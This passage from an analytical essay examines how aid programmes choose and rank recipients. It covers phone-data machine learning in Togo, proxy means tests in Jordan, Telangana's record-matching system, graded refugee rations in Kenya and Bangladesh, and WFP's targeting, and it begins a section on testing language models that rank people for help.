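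The second step ranked people within the 100 cantons. In September and October 2020, interviewers from Togo's statistics institute phoned thousands of mobile subscribers who probably lived there, and 8,915 of the interviews were usable. The interviewers asked about 12 traits, because a full consumption survey covers more than 200 items and takes about three hours, which is too long for a phone call. The researchers used the answers in a proxy means test to estimate each person's daily consumption. This estimate was the label, the value that a model would be trained to predict from phone records.

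Togo's two phone companies supplied metadata on who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which tower, along with mobile data use and mobile-money transactions. The researchers turned each subscriber's records into roughly a thousand features, such as the number of contacts or the share of calls made at night. They trained a model to predict the label from these features by adding up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The trained model could score people no one had interviewed. Those who registered in the 100 cantons and had a predicted consumption below $1.25 a day qualified for cash.

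Many of the most influential features recorded where people made their calls. In the rural survey, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the label, and a version that used only location features reached 0.35. Much of the model's accuracy therefore came from location, which raises the same objection as including region in a proxy means test.

### How many of the poorest it found

Aiken and colleagues tested the ranking by training the model on nine-tenths of a survey, ranking the remaining tenth and repeating this until they had ranked everyone. They ran one test on the rural phone survey and another on a national survey from 2018–19, in which interviewers visited homes and measured consumption. The last column of the table covers only the rural households in the national survey and comes from a working-paper version of the study, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2021), *Machine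 Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting*. Each figure is a method's recall, the share of the poorest 29% it selects when there are places for 29%.

| Who comes first | Rural phone survey, proxy label (8,915 people) | National survey, measured consumption (4,171 households) | Rural part of the national survey (2,306 households) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 30% | 29% | 29% |
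| Poorest cantons | 33% | 48% | 36% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger units) | 39% | 45% | 37% |
| Farm workers | 41% | 52% | 37% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% | 40% | 36% |
| Lowest score from phone model | 47% | 50% | 43% |
| Lowest score on proxy means test | – | 63% | 54% |

In the rural test, the phone model missed 53% of the poorest, while the two geographic methods the government had considered missed 61% and 67%. In the national simulation, the phone model had almost no advantage over the geographic methods, and paying farm workers first worked slightly better than the model. The published 4 to 21% reduction in exclusion errors is proportional, equivalent to 2 to 14 percentage points.

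The 47% also needs care because the "poorest" people in the rural test are those whom a proxy means test rated poorest. That test explains about 48% of the variation in consumption, and the phone model was trained to predict its results. The test would rate a woman like the widow with the metal roof as well off, so leaving her out would count as correct. In the last column, which uses consumption measured by interviewers, recall falls to 43% and the lead over geography to 6 or 7 points. That column covers all of rural Togo and an earlier year, so it isn't a precise correction, but it is probably closer to how well the programme reached people who were actually poor.

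The proxy means test's 63% also overstates how well it would work in practice, because its designers tested it on the same survey they had used to fit it, and such formulas lose accuracy as they age. Togo couldn't have used one in 2020 anyway, since nobody had collected the answers it needs from the whole population.

All these figures come from simulations using surveys done before the rural payments. Because of the pandemic, the researchers could not survey people afterwards to check how poor the actual recipients were. J-PAL reports that the transfers improved recipients' food security and mental health, which is good evidence that the cash helped but weak evidence about whether it went to those who needed it most.

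### How quickly the model aged

Phone-based targeting becomes less accurate as the model and phone records age, because people's fortunes and phone habits change. Aiken and colleagues measured this among the 7,064 people in the 2020 survey whose numbers had also been active in 2019. A model trained on current data identified 51% of the poorest in this group. A model about 18 months old identified 46% with current phone records and 44% with old ones. Choosing people by prefecture would have identified 43%.

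Most of the advantage over a simple map had therefore disappeared within two years. Those percentages also don't reflect that about 21% of the numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019, so the older records couldn't be used to score their owners. An agency that wants to reuse such a model has to pay for a new survey each time.

### What the fairness audit covered

Aiken and colleagues also compared groups by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They measured need-adjusted parity and the gap between a person's rank by phone score and their rank by measured consumption. The gap shows whether a method consistently ranks a group too high or too low.

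The audit found that the phone model did not systematically rank women lower than their poverty warranted. It also found no large errors against any ethnic or religious group, though small differences remained. No method selected every group in proportion to its share of the poor, and the geographic methods produced the largest mismatches. On this evidence, replacing geographic targeting with the phone model would not have made the programme less fair to the groups in the audit.

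But the audit examined a related model trained on the national survey, not the one that chose the recipients, because the rural survey lacked some of the information on groups. The researchers classified each household by the traits of its head, so a wife in a household headed by a man did not count as a woman. Neither of the audit's measures tested for equal recall. If the model makes larger errors for one group, it can miss more of that group's poorest members even when its rankings for the group are right on average.

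The audit's biggest gap is that it covered only people whose phone numbers appeared in the companies' records, which was true of 4,171 of the survey's 6,171 households. Households that gave no number were poorer, living on an average of $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. The audit could show whether the model treated phone users alike, but it could not cover people without phones, because they had no scores.

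### The chain of exclusions

A poor person had to pass six steps to receive rural Novissi money, and the model was the last. Aiken and colleagues estimated the share who passed each step.

| Step | Share who pass | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a voter card | 83–98% | Two different estimates of the adult population |
| Have a phone and SIM card | 50–85% | Half of rural adults own a phone; 85% of all households have one |
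| Have used the SIM from March to September 2020 | 72–97% | 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no outgoing calls or texts in those months |
| Hear of the programme and try to register | 35–46% | Programme records |
| Complete the registration | 72% | 176,517 of 245,454 people; the average registration took four attempts |
| Get a low enough score from the model | 47% | The rural test |

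Multiplying the lower figures gives 3.5% and multiplying the higher ones gives 12.6%, so by this calculation at most about one in eight of the poorest people in the 100 cantons received the money. A model that made no mistakes would have raised this only to between 8% and 27%, because so many people dropped out before the ranking.

Aiken and colleagues warn that the steps overlap, so multiplying their rates does not give a true overall rate. Someone without a voter card is probably also less likely to have a phone, and multiplication counts a person who lacks both twice. The working paper therefore follows the same people from step to step. Among the poorest 29% in the rural phone survey, nearly all had a voter card and 60% tried to register. Of those who tried, 79% succeeded, and the model selected 61% of those who succeeded. In all, 29% of this group passed every step.

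But everyone in that survey had an active phone. If half of the poorest rural adults had one, about 14% of all the poorest would have got through. The true share may be even lower, since programme records suggest that only about 35% of the poorest voters tried to register.

Women were much more likely than men to be excluded for lack of a phone. In rural Togo, 33% of women and 71% of men owned one. Suppose the model found 47% of the poorest phone owners of each sex. If people without phones count as missed, the model found 33% of the poorest men and 16% of the poorest women. A fairness audit of the model alone would not have detected this gap. The real gap may have been smaller, because phone ownership was rising and several people could register through one handset if each had a SIM card.

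Changing the ranking would not have solved this problem. The government paid people through their phones to avoid spreading the virus, so anyone without access to a phone would have received nothing under any of the methods in the table.

### Accuracy and cost in Afghanistan and Bangladesh

Two members of the Togo team, Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock, worked on similar studies in Afghanistan and Bangladesh. The method used in Togo was first developed on Afghan data, as described in *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022). That study used data from an anti-poverty programme in some of the poorest villages of Balkh province, where villagers had ranked one another and staff had then visited the poorest families to check for signs of extreme need, such as having no adult male earner or no productive assets. The researchers used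 the resulting list of "ultra-poor" households as their label.

Among 535 households with phone records, the phone model found 42% of the households that villagers and staff had identified as ultra-poor. An index of household assets found 49%, a detailed consumption survey found 45%, and random selection would have found 27%. The ultra-poor families that the phone model missed had better food security, on average, than those it found.

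In a simulation where 84% of households had a phone, the phone method's performance depended heavily on where the researchers ranked the households without one. It remained comparable to the survey methods if those households ranked first for cash, but did little better than chance if they ranked last.

The Bangladeshi study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), covers a GiveDirectly programme in Cox's Bazar, a southern district that hosts many Rohingya refugees. Researchers surveyed 5,006 local households and compared three ways to find the poorest 21%. A proxy means test found 52% of them, phone records 32% and village meetings 26%, while a random draw would find 21%. The comparison may be unfair to the villagers, because it measured poverty by consumption and they were asked to name the households with the lowest socio-economic status. They chose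 widows and widowers more often than the other two methods did, and may have known things about those households that a consumption survey doesn't record.

Phone records are the least accurate option in some of these comparisons, but scoring one more phone costs almost nothing. Interviewing a household for a proxy means test cost $1.25 in Bangladesh and typically costs about $4 elsewhere, so an agency that screens many households and has little to give each of them could spend much of its budget on interviews. Aiken and colleagues looked for the point where the savings outweigh the extra mistakes, valuing each recipient's gain with a utility curve that gives even more weight to gains by the poor than −1/c does.

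When interviews cost $4 each, phone records did better than a proxy means test in Bangladesh if the programme had less than $15 per household screened. With the Togolese data, the threshold was $51. Of 95 countries with data on social assistance budgets, 66 spend more than $51 per household and should prefer the proxy means test on either estimate, while 10 spend less than $15 and should prefer phone records.

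The Togolese threshold is probably too high. The calculation uses only households with phone records, so it leaves out the benefit of interviewers finding people without phones. In Bangladesh, the researchers ranked households without phones last, which makes the phone method look worse, although these households were only 4% of the sample. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) extends the Bangladeshi framework to the choice between spending on wider survey coverage, on accuracy and on the transfers themselves.

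Digital targeting can save time as well as money. J-PAL reports that a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, used it to cut the time needed to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half. J-PAL also cites a 2026 study of four countries, in which phone data estimated stable forms of poverty, such as a lack of assets, better than they estimated food security. Like a proxy means test, a phone model would therefore tend to favour Amina's family over Bashir's.

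### Novissi under the three checks

The fairness audit doesn't settle whether the program passes the non-discrimination check, because it compared groups rather than two versions of the same person. The phone features left out sex and ethnicity but included calling habits and location. If a poor woman lends her SIM card to a better-off cousin, the model may score her as richer even though she is just as hungry. The voter card requirement fails the check more clearly, because if two neighbours were equally poor, the one without a card still could not register.

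The most useful figure for the priority check is the correlation between people's ranks by phone score and their ranks by the label, which was only 0.38 in the rural test. If both measures roughly follow bell curves, the phone ranking put the poorer of two randomly chosen people first about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On the national survey, the same calculation gives 65% for phone records and 76% for the proxy means test.

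The ranking often put people in lesser need ahead of people in greater need, but less often than the geographic methods available in the rural programme. The government expanded Novissi in November 2020, just after the phone survey ended, whereas Togo did not plan to create a social registry until 2022. Waiting for the registry would have produced a better ranking but left hungry people without cash in the meantime. It was reasonable to accept the less accurate list for a single emergency payment. Doing so would be much harder to defend for a permanent programme, where officials would have time to visit people.

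Novissi did worst on the coverage check. About 154,000 people registered, but the 100 cantons had about 529,000 voters, so roughly seven in ten voters were not on the list, nor was anyone without a voter card. Some of them didn't need the money, but the figures on phone ownership suggest that many were poorer than the people who registered.

The Afghan simulation suggests that serving households without phones first would be a partial remedy. In Togo, where those households tend to be poorer, this would probably have directed more aid to people in greater need. It would not have done so in Cox's Bazar, where households without phones were slightly better off than the rest. Togo's government would have had to pay these people in person and watch for applicants who hid their phones. Aiken and colleagues recommend manual enrolment and appeals for people whom a phone-based system misses.

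## Rules that withdraw or reduce aid: Jordan, India, Kenya and Bangladesh

Togo used a phone score to choose who would get new money. Governments and aid agencies also use rules to stop or reduce aid that people already rely on. A family wrongly cut off loses food or cash it had planned around, sometimes after years of receiving it. Four such programmes, in Jordan, the Indian state of Telangana, and refugee camps in Kenya and Bangladesh, used less machine learning than Togo's did, and two show no sign of using any.

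| Programme | Machine learning | Fixed rules | Human judgement | Cost of a wrong classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takaful, Jordan | None confirmed | 57 weighted indicators and some automatic exclusions | Officials adjust the weights and visit homes | No monthly cash |
| Samagra Vedika, Telangana | Matches records from different databases | Limits on income, cars, jobs and businesses | Officials may overrule the software if they give evidence | No subsidized grain |
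| Differentiated assistance, Kenya | None reported | Four categories based on household traits and records | Refugees helped to choose the criteria, and staff review complaints | No food at first, a smaller ration later |
| Rohingya camps, Bangladesh | None reported | Three levels of food insecurity | WFP consulted refugees about the analysis | Up to $5 less per person a month |

### Jordan: a formula with 57 indicators

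Jordan's government launched Takaful, a monthly cash programme, in 2019 with the help of World Bank loans. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the country's social protection agency, the National Aid Fund, chose recipients as of June 2023. The Fund first removed households that didn't meet its eligibility rules. The head of the household had to be a Jordanian citizen who didn't work for the government or the army, and the household had to be below the official poverty line. A car less than five years old, or a business worth 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or more, disqualified the whole family.

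In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, and more met the eligibility rules than the Fund could enroll. The Fund therefore ranked the eligible households with a version of the proxy means test, which estimates income and wealth from 57 indicators such as family size, illness, housing, livestock, and use of water and electricity. Much of the data came from a registry linked to 37 government agencies. The households estimated to be poorest received 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month.

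The Fund would not publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were "constantly changing". The government explained that the method sorts poor households into ten layers, each with 100 sub-layers. Human Rights Watch showed this explanation to two researchers at the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, who could not tell whether officials had set the weights or a model had learned them. The Fund's other disclosures are consistent with an ordinary formula that officials revise from time to time.

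Human Rights Watch found several ways the formula could miss hardship, including through a rule meant to prevent false claims. After an audit found people claiming high expenses and no income, the Fund began to require applicants to report an income of at least about 80% of their expenses. Applicants said the online form rejected any expenses above income. If the reported income was higher than the formula's estimate, the Fund used the reported figure. A coffee shop worker in Amman earned 250 dinars a month, but paid 140 in rent and 320 for bills and other costs. To report those expenses truthfully, he would have had to claim an income of about 370 dinars, so he understated them. A man who had lost his job as a pharmacist's assistant reported an income of 300 dinars that he didn't have. If the formula's own estimate for him was below 300, the Fund used his invented income instead, which moved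 him down the list.

Owning a car can also count against a family. In al-Burbaita, a poor village in the south, people use old cars to fetch water. One family there received Takaful in 2021 and lost it in 2022. The mother blames the car, which they often can't afford to fuel. Some neighbours have transferred their cars to a local activist, who says he has six or seven in his name. The registry then lists several cars under one man and none under the families who transferred them, so car ownership becomes a less accurate measure of poverty once people know about the rule.

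The formula also treated high electricity use as a sign of wealth. That may be right on average, but a poor family in a badly insulated flat with an old refrigerator can use a lot of electricity.

The most serious fault was in how the Fund counted family members. Larger families were more likely to qualify, but only Jordanian members counted, and Jordanian women generally can't pass on their citizenship to a husband or children. A Jordanian woman with a Syrian husband and three children therefore counted as a household of one. A Jordanian man with a Syrian wife and three children could pass on his citizenship and have a household of five, although both families had five people to feed. The rule itself fails the non-discrimination check, and making the other 56 indicators more accurate wouldn't fix it. Jordan's government isn't a humanitarian agency and may reasonably put its own citizens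 first, but this rule disadvantages Jordanian women even though they are citizens.

The Fund replied that no indicator excludes a household by itself, apart from owning a newer car or a larger business, and that about a quarter of recipients own a car. It also said that households headed by women get a better ranking, other things being equal. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective programmes, and said it expected to release the results of an evaluation of the formula in July 2023.

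Neither these replies nor the Human Rights Watch interviews show how often the formula was wrong. The 36 applicants interviewed were not a representative sample, and most could only guess why the Fund had turned them down. The Fund received nearly 300,000 more applications than it had places, so it would have had to refuse many poor families even with a perfect ranking. The interviews are much better evidence of how errors arise, and the rule on expenses would make the formula inaccurate for anyone who lives on credit.

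### Telangana: a rickshaw puller with another man's car

India subsidizes grain for about two-thirds of its population. In Telangana, a southern state, families collect it with a food security card. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), the text of an investigation Al Jazeera published that January, describes a system called Samagra Vedika. The private company Posidex Technologies built it in 2016 to help Hyderabad police profile suspects. The state tried it on food cards that year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018.

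Samagra Vedika checks food cards by screening families for grounds to disqualify them, rather than ranking them by need. Under the state's rules, a family can't have a card if it earns more than 150,000 rupees ($1,823) a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city, owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, or has a member with a regular job. To apply the rules, officials need to match each person to their records in as many as 30 databases.

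Amnesty International (2024) explains that the machine learning technique, called entity resolution, helps when departments spell the same name or address differently. The software first discards pairs of records that obviously belong to different people. A model then compares the names, addresses and dates of birth in each remaining pair and scores how likely they are to refer to the same person. Finally, the software groups the records that seem to match into a single profile. If the profile includes a car registration, the fixed rule against car ownership applies.

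Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living. Her late husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The software wrongly matched him with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. The state cancelled the family's card in 2016. In 2021, while Syed Ali was ill with cancer, it rejected her application to renew the card because of the car. With help from a charity, she traced the car to its real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but then told her that her family earned too much, which was also untrue, according to the Al Jazeera reporters.

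A false record can disqualify a family under an absolute rule, whereas in a weighted formula it only shifts the family's score. Bee qualified for priority as a widow and as a person over 60, but neither could count once the software had wrongly listed her husband as a car owner. Jordan included cars more than five years old in its weighted formula but excluded families that owned newer ones, so a false record of a newer car would have done more damage than one of an older car.

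Officials in Telangana could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but according to the Pulitzer Center text, they often sided with it even when a family had proof. The state's head of information technology, Jayesh Ranjan, defended the system by saying that the old inspections depended on officials' discretion and bred corruption. That is a fair complaint about the old method, but a visit to Bee's house would have shown that she had no car.

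The number of families who suffered this way is uncertain. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 applications without notice. Samagra Vedika didn't exist for the first two years of that period, so it can't be responsible for all of these decisions. The government says the software links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that most of these errors have been corrected. But 5% of 1.86 million is 93,000 cards, each of which provides food for a family.

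In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to visit the families and check the roughly 1.9 million cards cancelled since 2016. The News Minute reported that the judges said the state should have been more cautious before cancelling them. By July 2022, officials had received 491,899 applications for a re-check and dealt with 205,734. They approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5%.

The investigation treats 7.5% as a minimum rate of wrongful cancellation, but the true rate could be higher or lower. About three-quarters of the families whose cards were cancelled did not apply. Some may have moved away or become richer, and others may have given up or never heard of the order. A family rightly cut off in 2017 might have become poor by 2022. The officials who rejected the other 92.5% worked for the same state that had refused Bee twice. The re-check does prove that thousands of families entitled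 to grain had no card.

David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, suspects that incentives make this worse. The designers have to choose how similar two records must be before the software treats them as one person. A looser standard finds more hidden cars but also assigns more cars to the wrong people. A government that has paid for the system needs to show savings, which favours a loose standard. Outsiders cannot check which standard Posidex chose, because the state refused to release the code and Amnesty had to abandon its own audit for lack of access.

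South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that Telangana went on to use the same system for new applications. By mid-May 2025 the government had missed its January and March deadlines for giving families the new cards and seemed likely to miss a third that month, according to Telangana Today's *Wait for new ration cards continues* (2025). The state has since issued 561,000 cards and now gives free rice to about 84% of the population, if the figures in Particle.news' *Telangana Launches 5.61 Lakh New Ration Cards in Single-Phase Drive* are right.

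Hyderabad Mail's *Forum flags Telangana free rice distribution* reports a civic group's complaint that such a broad programme ignores the state's own income limits. The group has a point about the law. But a programme that feeds five families in six should never leave out any of the poorest sixth, and an automated search for disqualifying records can exclude them because their names happen to match someone else's.

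### Kenya: food for the first two categories

Kenya hosts more than 835,000 refugees, most of them in the Dadaab camps near Somalia and in Kakuma and Kalobeyei in the north-west. For decades, all camp residents got the same ration. Yahya (2025), a refugee who has lived in Kakuma for more than ten years, describes this in *Rethinking Refugee Differentiated Assistance Model* as uniform support that took no account of need. In August 2025, WFP replaced the uniform ration with "differentiated assistance", which it had developed with UNHCR and Kenya's Department of Refugee Services.

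The World Bank's *Building Evidence to Enhance the Welfare of Refugees and Host Communities* (2026) explains how the agencies sorted people. Over 18 months, more than 6,000 refugees discussed what distinguishes households that can meet their basic needs from those that can't. The agencies combined the results with a household registry, business licences, employment records and dates of arrival. WFP (2025) reports that the registry covered 828,331 people in 138,056 households. Ikanda and Owiso (2026), in *The Ramifications of Aid Cuts on Refugee Lives*, list the main signs of vulnerability, including recent arrival, disability, a severely malnourished child, and a female household head without formal education.

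The agencies sorted refugees into four categories. Category 1, the most vulnerable, held 29% of refugees, Category 2 held 40%, Category 3 ("partially self-reliant") held 16%, and Category 4 ("self-reliant") held 4%. The agencies never categorized the remaining 11%, some of whom had moved elsewhere.

The table shows monthly rations as a percentage of a minimum food basket. The last column shows what the ration would be if the same amount of aid were divided equally among all refugees, including the 11% without a category.

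| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| December 2025 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 37% |
| April–September 2026 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 50% |

The August rations reached 512,887 people, or 69% of the refugees, according to WFP (2025). Equal shares would have given everyone about 20% of a full ration, which is about what Category 2 received. In effect, WFP took that 20% from everyone outside the first two categories and used it to double the ration of Category 1. The families who lost their whole ration received 32 percentage points less than in July, but 12 of those points came from the shrinking budget and would have been lost under equal shares too.

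More than a third of the people outside the first two categories had no category. If they were still in the camps, they lost their food without anyone having judged that they could manage without it, which is a failure of the coverage check. The data on Category 3 also had gaps. MacDonald (2025), in *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees*, interviewed 18 refugee leaders and learned that many people in this category had refused the first assessment because they feared it was part of a plan to make them Kenyan citizens. If missing answers made a household look less needy, refusing out of fear lowered its priority for aid.

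Protests began before the new rations were introduced. A demonstration in Kalobeyei turned violent on 28 July, after WFP had suspended cash payments and cut food. Police killed at least two people during protests against the new system. By the autumn, demonstrations had stopped, mainly because armed police stood guard at food distributions. Refugees sold the iron sheets from their roofs to buy food, and many South Sudanese went home.

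WFP set up a procedure with its partners for reviewing categories and planned an extra distribution in September for households that it had moved up. In late September, new donations let it give Category 3 a cash payment worth 20% of the food basket. A new survey of people who thought they were in the wrong category was under way in October. By December, WFP was reaching 604,036 refugees. A budget revision for April to September 2026 raised the rations of Categories 1 and 2 again but left Category 3 at 20%. The gap between Categories 2 and 3 is therefore twice as wide as in August 2025, even though nobody in Category 3 gets less than before.

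### Should anyone rank people who are nearly all poor?

In allAfrica's *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid*, Madison Bakewell, Vittorio Bruni and Olivier Sterck oppose sorting refugees by need. They argue that cutting off a family that can't manage may kill someone, while giving a ration to a family in Kakuma that could manage without it wastes very little, because virtually everybody there is poor and families with slightly more are expected to share. They also argue that accurate sorting is expensive, since casual work and money from relatives come and go, and each new survey uses funds that could buy food.

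None of the refugees interviewed supported the system, including those in the categories it favoured. "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful", one single mother said. Another single mother, who had young children and no job, was in Category 3. Shopkeepers who had sold food on credit were closing their shops because their customers no longer had aid payments to pledge against their debts.

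WFP explains its reasons in WFP's *Kenya country strategic plan, revision [2]* (2025) and in its later reports. The number of refugees had grown while funding fell, and WFP thought aid based on need would also help some families become self-reliant. If money runs short, the plan puts Categories 1 and 2 first so that aid reaches those with the greatest need. A uniform 20% ration would have given a disabled widow with no income the same amount as a trader with a shop.

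Whether the two groups differ that much is partly a question of fact. According to the World Bank, 49% of refugees in Kakuma and 72% in Kalobeyei lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, and 71% and 76% of households, respectively, were short of food. So "virtually everyone" is too strong if poverty means falling below that line. But only 6% of refugees in the camps had work that year, and everyone was still getting rations, so aid probably kept many of the other households above the line. Withdrawing food from those households because they look better off would push them below it.

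Ikanda and Owiso add that Kenya's government has admitted to lacking adequate economic data for the categories and has promised better data in a second phase. Inadequate data is a weak basis for taking away a family's entire ration. I find the Oxford researchers' case convincing for Category 3 in August 2025. It is weaker for Category 4, a small group whose members the agencies could check against business licences and employment records. It also applies less to 2026, when aid was again enough to give most people more than half of a food basket.

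Their article blames the new categories for some harm that the budget caused. Shops would also have lost customers if everyone had received 20% rations. MacDonald's interviews offer a cleaner comparison, because cash returned only for Category 3. Leaders said this restored some hope and slowed departures. MacDonald also found that people in Categories 1 and 2 were sharing their food with neighbours in 3 and 4. This kept some excluded families from starving, but it partly undid the ranking by spreading the extra food meant for the most vulnerable across the camp.

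### Graded rations for the Rohingya

About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live in camps in Bangladesh, most of them in Cox's Bazar. In April 2026, WFP stopped giving them all the same amount of food assistance, but it did not cut anyone off. According to WFP, households it considers extremely food insecure get $12 per person a month, highly food insecure households get $10, and the rest get $7. The extremely food insecure group includes households headed by children, those headed by women or old people without an able-bodied man, and those with a disabled member. Refugees on the island of Bhasan Char get a dollar more at each level because prices are higher there.

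WFP analyzed the gap between what families need and what they can cover themselves, and says even $7 is enough to meet minimum food needs. It also says lack of money was not the reason for the change, though it mentions global funding constraints in the same statement. The $7 claim is true for a family only if WFP has correctly estimated that family's own resources. A family of five loses $25 a month if it is placed in the group that receives the least aid but belongs in the one that receives the most. That is a serious loss for people with almost no income, but much smaller than losing all $60.

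The size of the difference in aid between groups matters most when the classification is unreliable. Suppose half the households in a camp can provide 20% of the food they need and the other half can provide 60%. An agency has enough food to give everyone another 20%. It has a score meant to separate the two halves, and it considers three policies that use the same amount of food. It can ignore the score and give every household 20%. It can give 30% to households that score as poorer and 10% to the others. Or it can give 40% to households that score as poorer and nothing to the others. The table shows the share of its food needs each household would have under each policy.

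| | Equal rations (20/20) | Graded rations (30/10) | Cut-off (40/0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer, classified correctly | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Poorer, misclassified | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Better off, classified correctly | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Better off, misclassified | 80% | 90% | 100% |

With a perfect score, the cut-off is the best policy, because every household ends up with 60%. With errors, it produces both the hungriest households in the table and the best fed. To compare the policies, one can value food with the −1/c curve from the discussion of need and benefit, which gives strong priority to those who have least. The total value then depends on the share of households in each half that the score puts in the wrong group:

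- Below about 6%, the cut-off does best.
- Between about 6% and 32%, graded rations do best.
- Above about 32%, equal rations do best.

A typical proxy means test falls in the middle range. If a formula explains half of the variation in consumption, and both predicted and actual consumption follow bell curves, it puts a quarter of households on the wrong side of the median. That share falls from 28% to 22% as the variation explained rises from 40% to 60%.

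The example exaggerates the harm of a cut-off because real households don't fall into two neat halves, and many of those on the wrong side are close to the line, where a mistake matters less. A different curve would also move the boundaries. Regardless of these details, the less an agency trusts its scores, the less it should let them change what people get. Someone who cares only about the worst-off household would choose equal rations as soon as the score made any mistakes.

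Graded rations keep the same ranking as a cut-off based on the same score, so they fail the priority check just as often, but each failure does less harm. People also have less reason to hide a car or attack a neighbour over a better category, because less aid depends on the category.

People may still dislike payments that vary with a household's rank. Until 2021, Jordan used this rank to decide both whether a household got aid and how much. The National Aid Fund stopped using rank to set the amount after recipients complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing, and based payments on family size and events such as disability instead. Three levels with published reasons, as in Bangladesh, are easier to explain than a thousand possible scores. But Jordan kept the cut-off, so households that were refused still got nothing.

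### What WFP knows about its own targeting

One good argument against spreading aid widely is that very small rations may do nobody much good. WFP makes this argument in its own strategic evaluation (WFP, 2026), which examined how the agency chose and ranked recipients from January 2019 to May 2025. The evaluation drew on case studies in seven countries, hundreds of interviews and focus groups, and a survey of staff in 52 country offices. When money ran short, offices usually cut rations or the length of assistance, and sometimes also cut the number of recipients. Outside programmes with conditions such as work, more than 90% of WFP's in-kind food rations in 2023 and 80% in 2024 did not meet nutritional needs.

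WFP now advises its offices to avoid rations below 70% of daily requirements, allowing for what households can provide themselves. In its strategic plan for 2026 to 2029, it promises to help fewer people with better assistance. These policies push WFP towards cut-offs, while the example above favours graded rations.

Both can be right, because they assume different things about small amounts of food. Pictet's dose of serum is useless if a doctor divides it. A small ration can still help a family that has some other food, since going from 20% to 30% of what it needs probably does more good than going from 90% to 100%. But if the family has nothing else, a 10% ration won't keep it alive, and the case for concentrating aid is much stronger. An agency therefore needs to know what people have besides the ration. In Kakuma after August 2025, many people had little other food, so a cut-off was dangerous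 for those it excluded, and a tiny equal ration would have been dangerous for everyone without other food.

The evaluation found that WFP doesn't systematically collect data on inclusion and exclusion errors, a gap that earlier audits had pointed out. Of the seven countries, only Jordan had monitoring that compared food insecurity among people who got aid and people who didn't. WFP offices most often choose recipients of food or cash by asking communities. Offices with good data often use scores, and a growing number combine the two. WFP can't say which method finds hungry people best or at what cost, and its offices rarely write down why they chose the method they use.

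The evaluators nevertheless conclude that the methods were largely appropriate for reaching the most vulnerable. Their conclusion seems to rest mainly on the opinions of staff and others they consulted. Those opinions have some value, especially when they come from people who know a place well, but a household that WFP has missed is unlikely to appear in a meeting about WFP's work. A survey of people who received no aid would have been better evidence.

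Some findings point to particular errors. WFP often starts by choosing whole areas with high severity ratings, which leaves out hungry families elsewhere, much as OCHA's count did in Burkina Faso. Staff may use a category such as "headed by a woman" without checking whether those households are more likely to be hungry in that place. Community meetings sometimes lack safeguards against local elites who favor their own people, and women may have little real say. Offices also tend to fix the number of recipients early, when they sign contracts and order food, so there may be no ration left for someone who later proves on appeal that they belong on the list.

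More accurate targeting costs money, and WFP is losing funding. It plans to abolish several targeting adviser posts in 2026 and close the unit it runs with UNHCR to improve targeting for refugees. The evaluators expect people to ask whether rigorous targeting is still worth the cost. That depends on how much needs differ. Spending 5% of a budget on interviews is worthwhile if they find families who would otherwise starve, but not if they mostly separate the very poor from the slightly less poor.

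The evaluation also leaves WFP, the world's largest humanitarian organization, to decide what its purpose is. It could be a provider of last resort that finds the neediest people in the hardest places and accepts the high cost of reaching each one. Or it could try to save and improve as many lives as possible, which would favour places where aid is cheaper to deliver. The evaluation recommends that offices give more weight to cost-effectiveness when they choose among groups "facing the same severity of need", which resolves a small part of the dispute between need and benefit in a way that impartiality allows.

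## How language models rank people competing for help

The programmes in Jordan, Kenya and Bangladesh ranked people by written criteria, whereas a language model's rankings depend on patterns learned in training. Researchers can therefore learn its criteria only by giving it cases and recording whom it ranks first. They have done this with homeless households, scholars asking for research papers, and emergency patients. None of the experiments took place inside an aid agency, and all used models weaker than current ones.

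Many of them use a *swap test*, which applies the non-discrimination check by changing one trait in a case file, such as sex or nationality, and seeing whether the ranking changes. A *triage assistant* is an AI system that ranks people for a human who hands out aid or care. A swap test can't show whether the assistant puts greater need first, so researchers have to compare its ranking with an independent measure of need.

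### Homeless households in St. Louis

The experiment closest to an agency's own work, *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025), used real case files from St. Louis, Missouri. The files were questionnaires that homeless people answered between 2021 and 2024, with questions such as where they sleep and how long they have gone without stable housing. They covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep the files confidential, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, which are both small.

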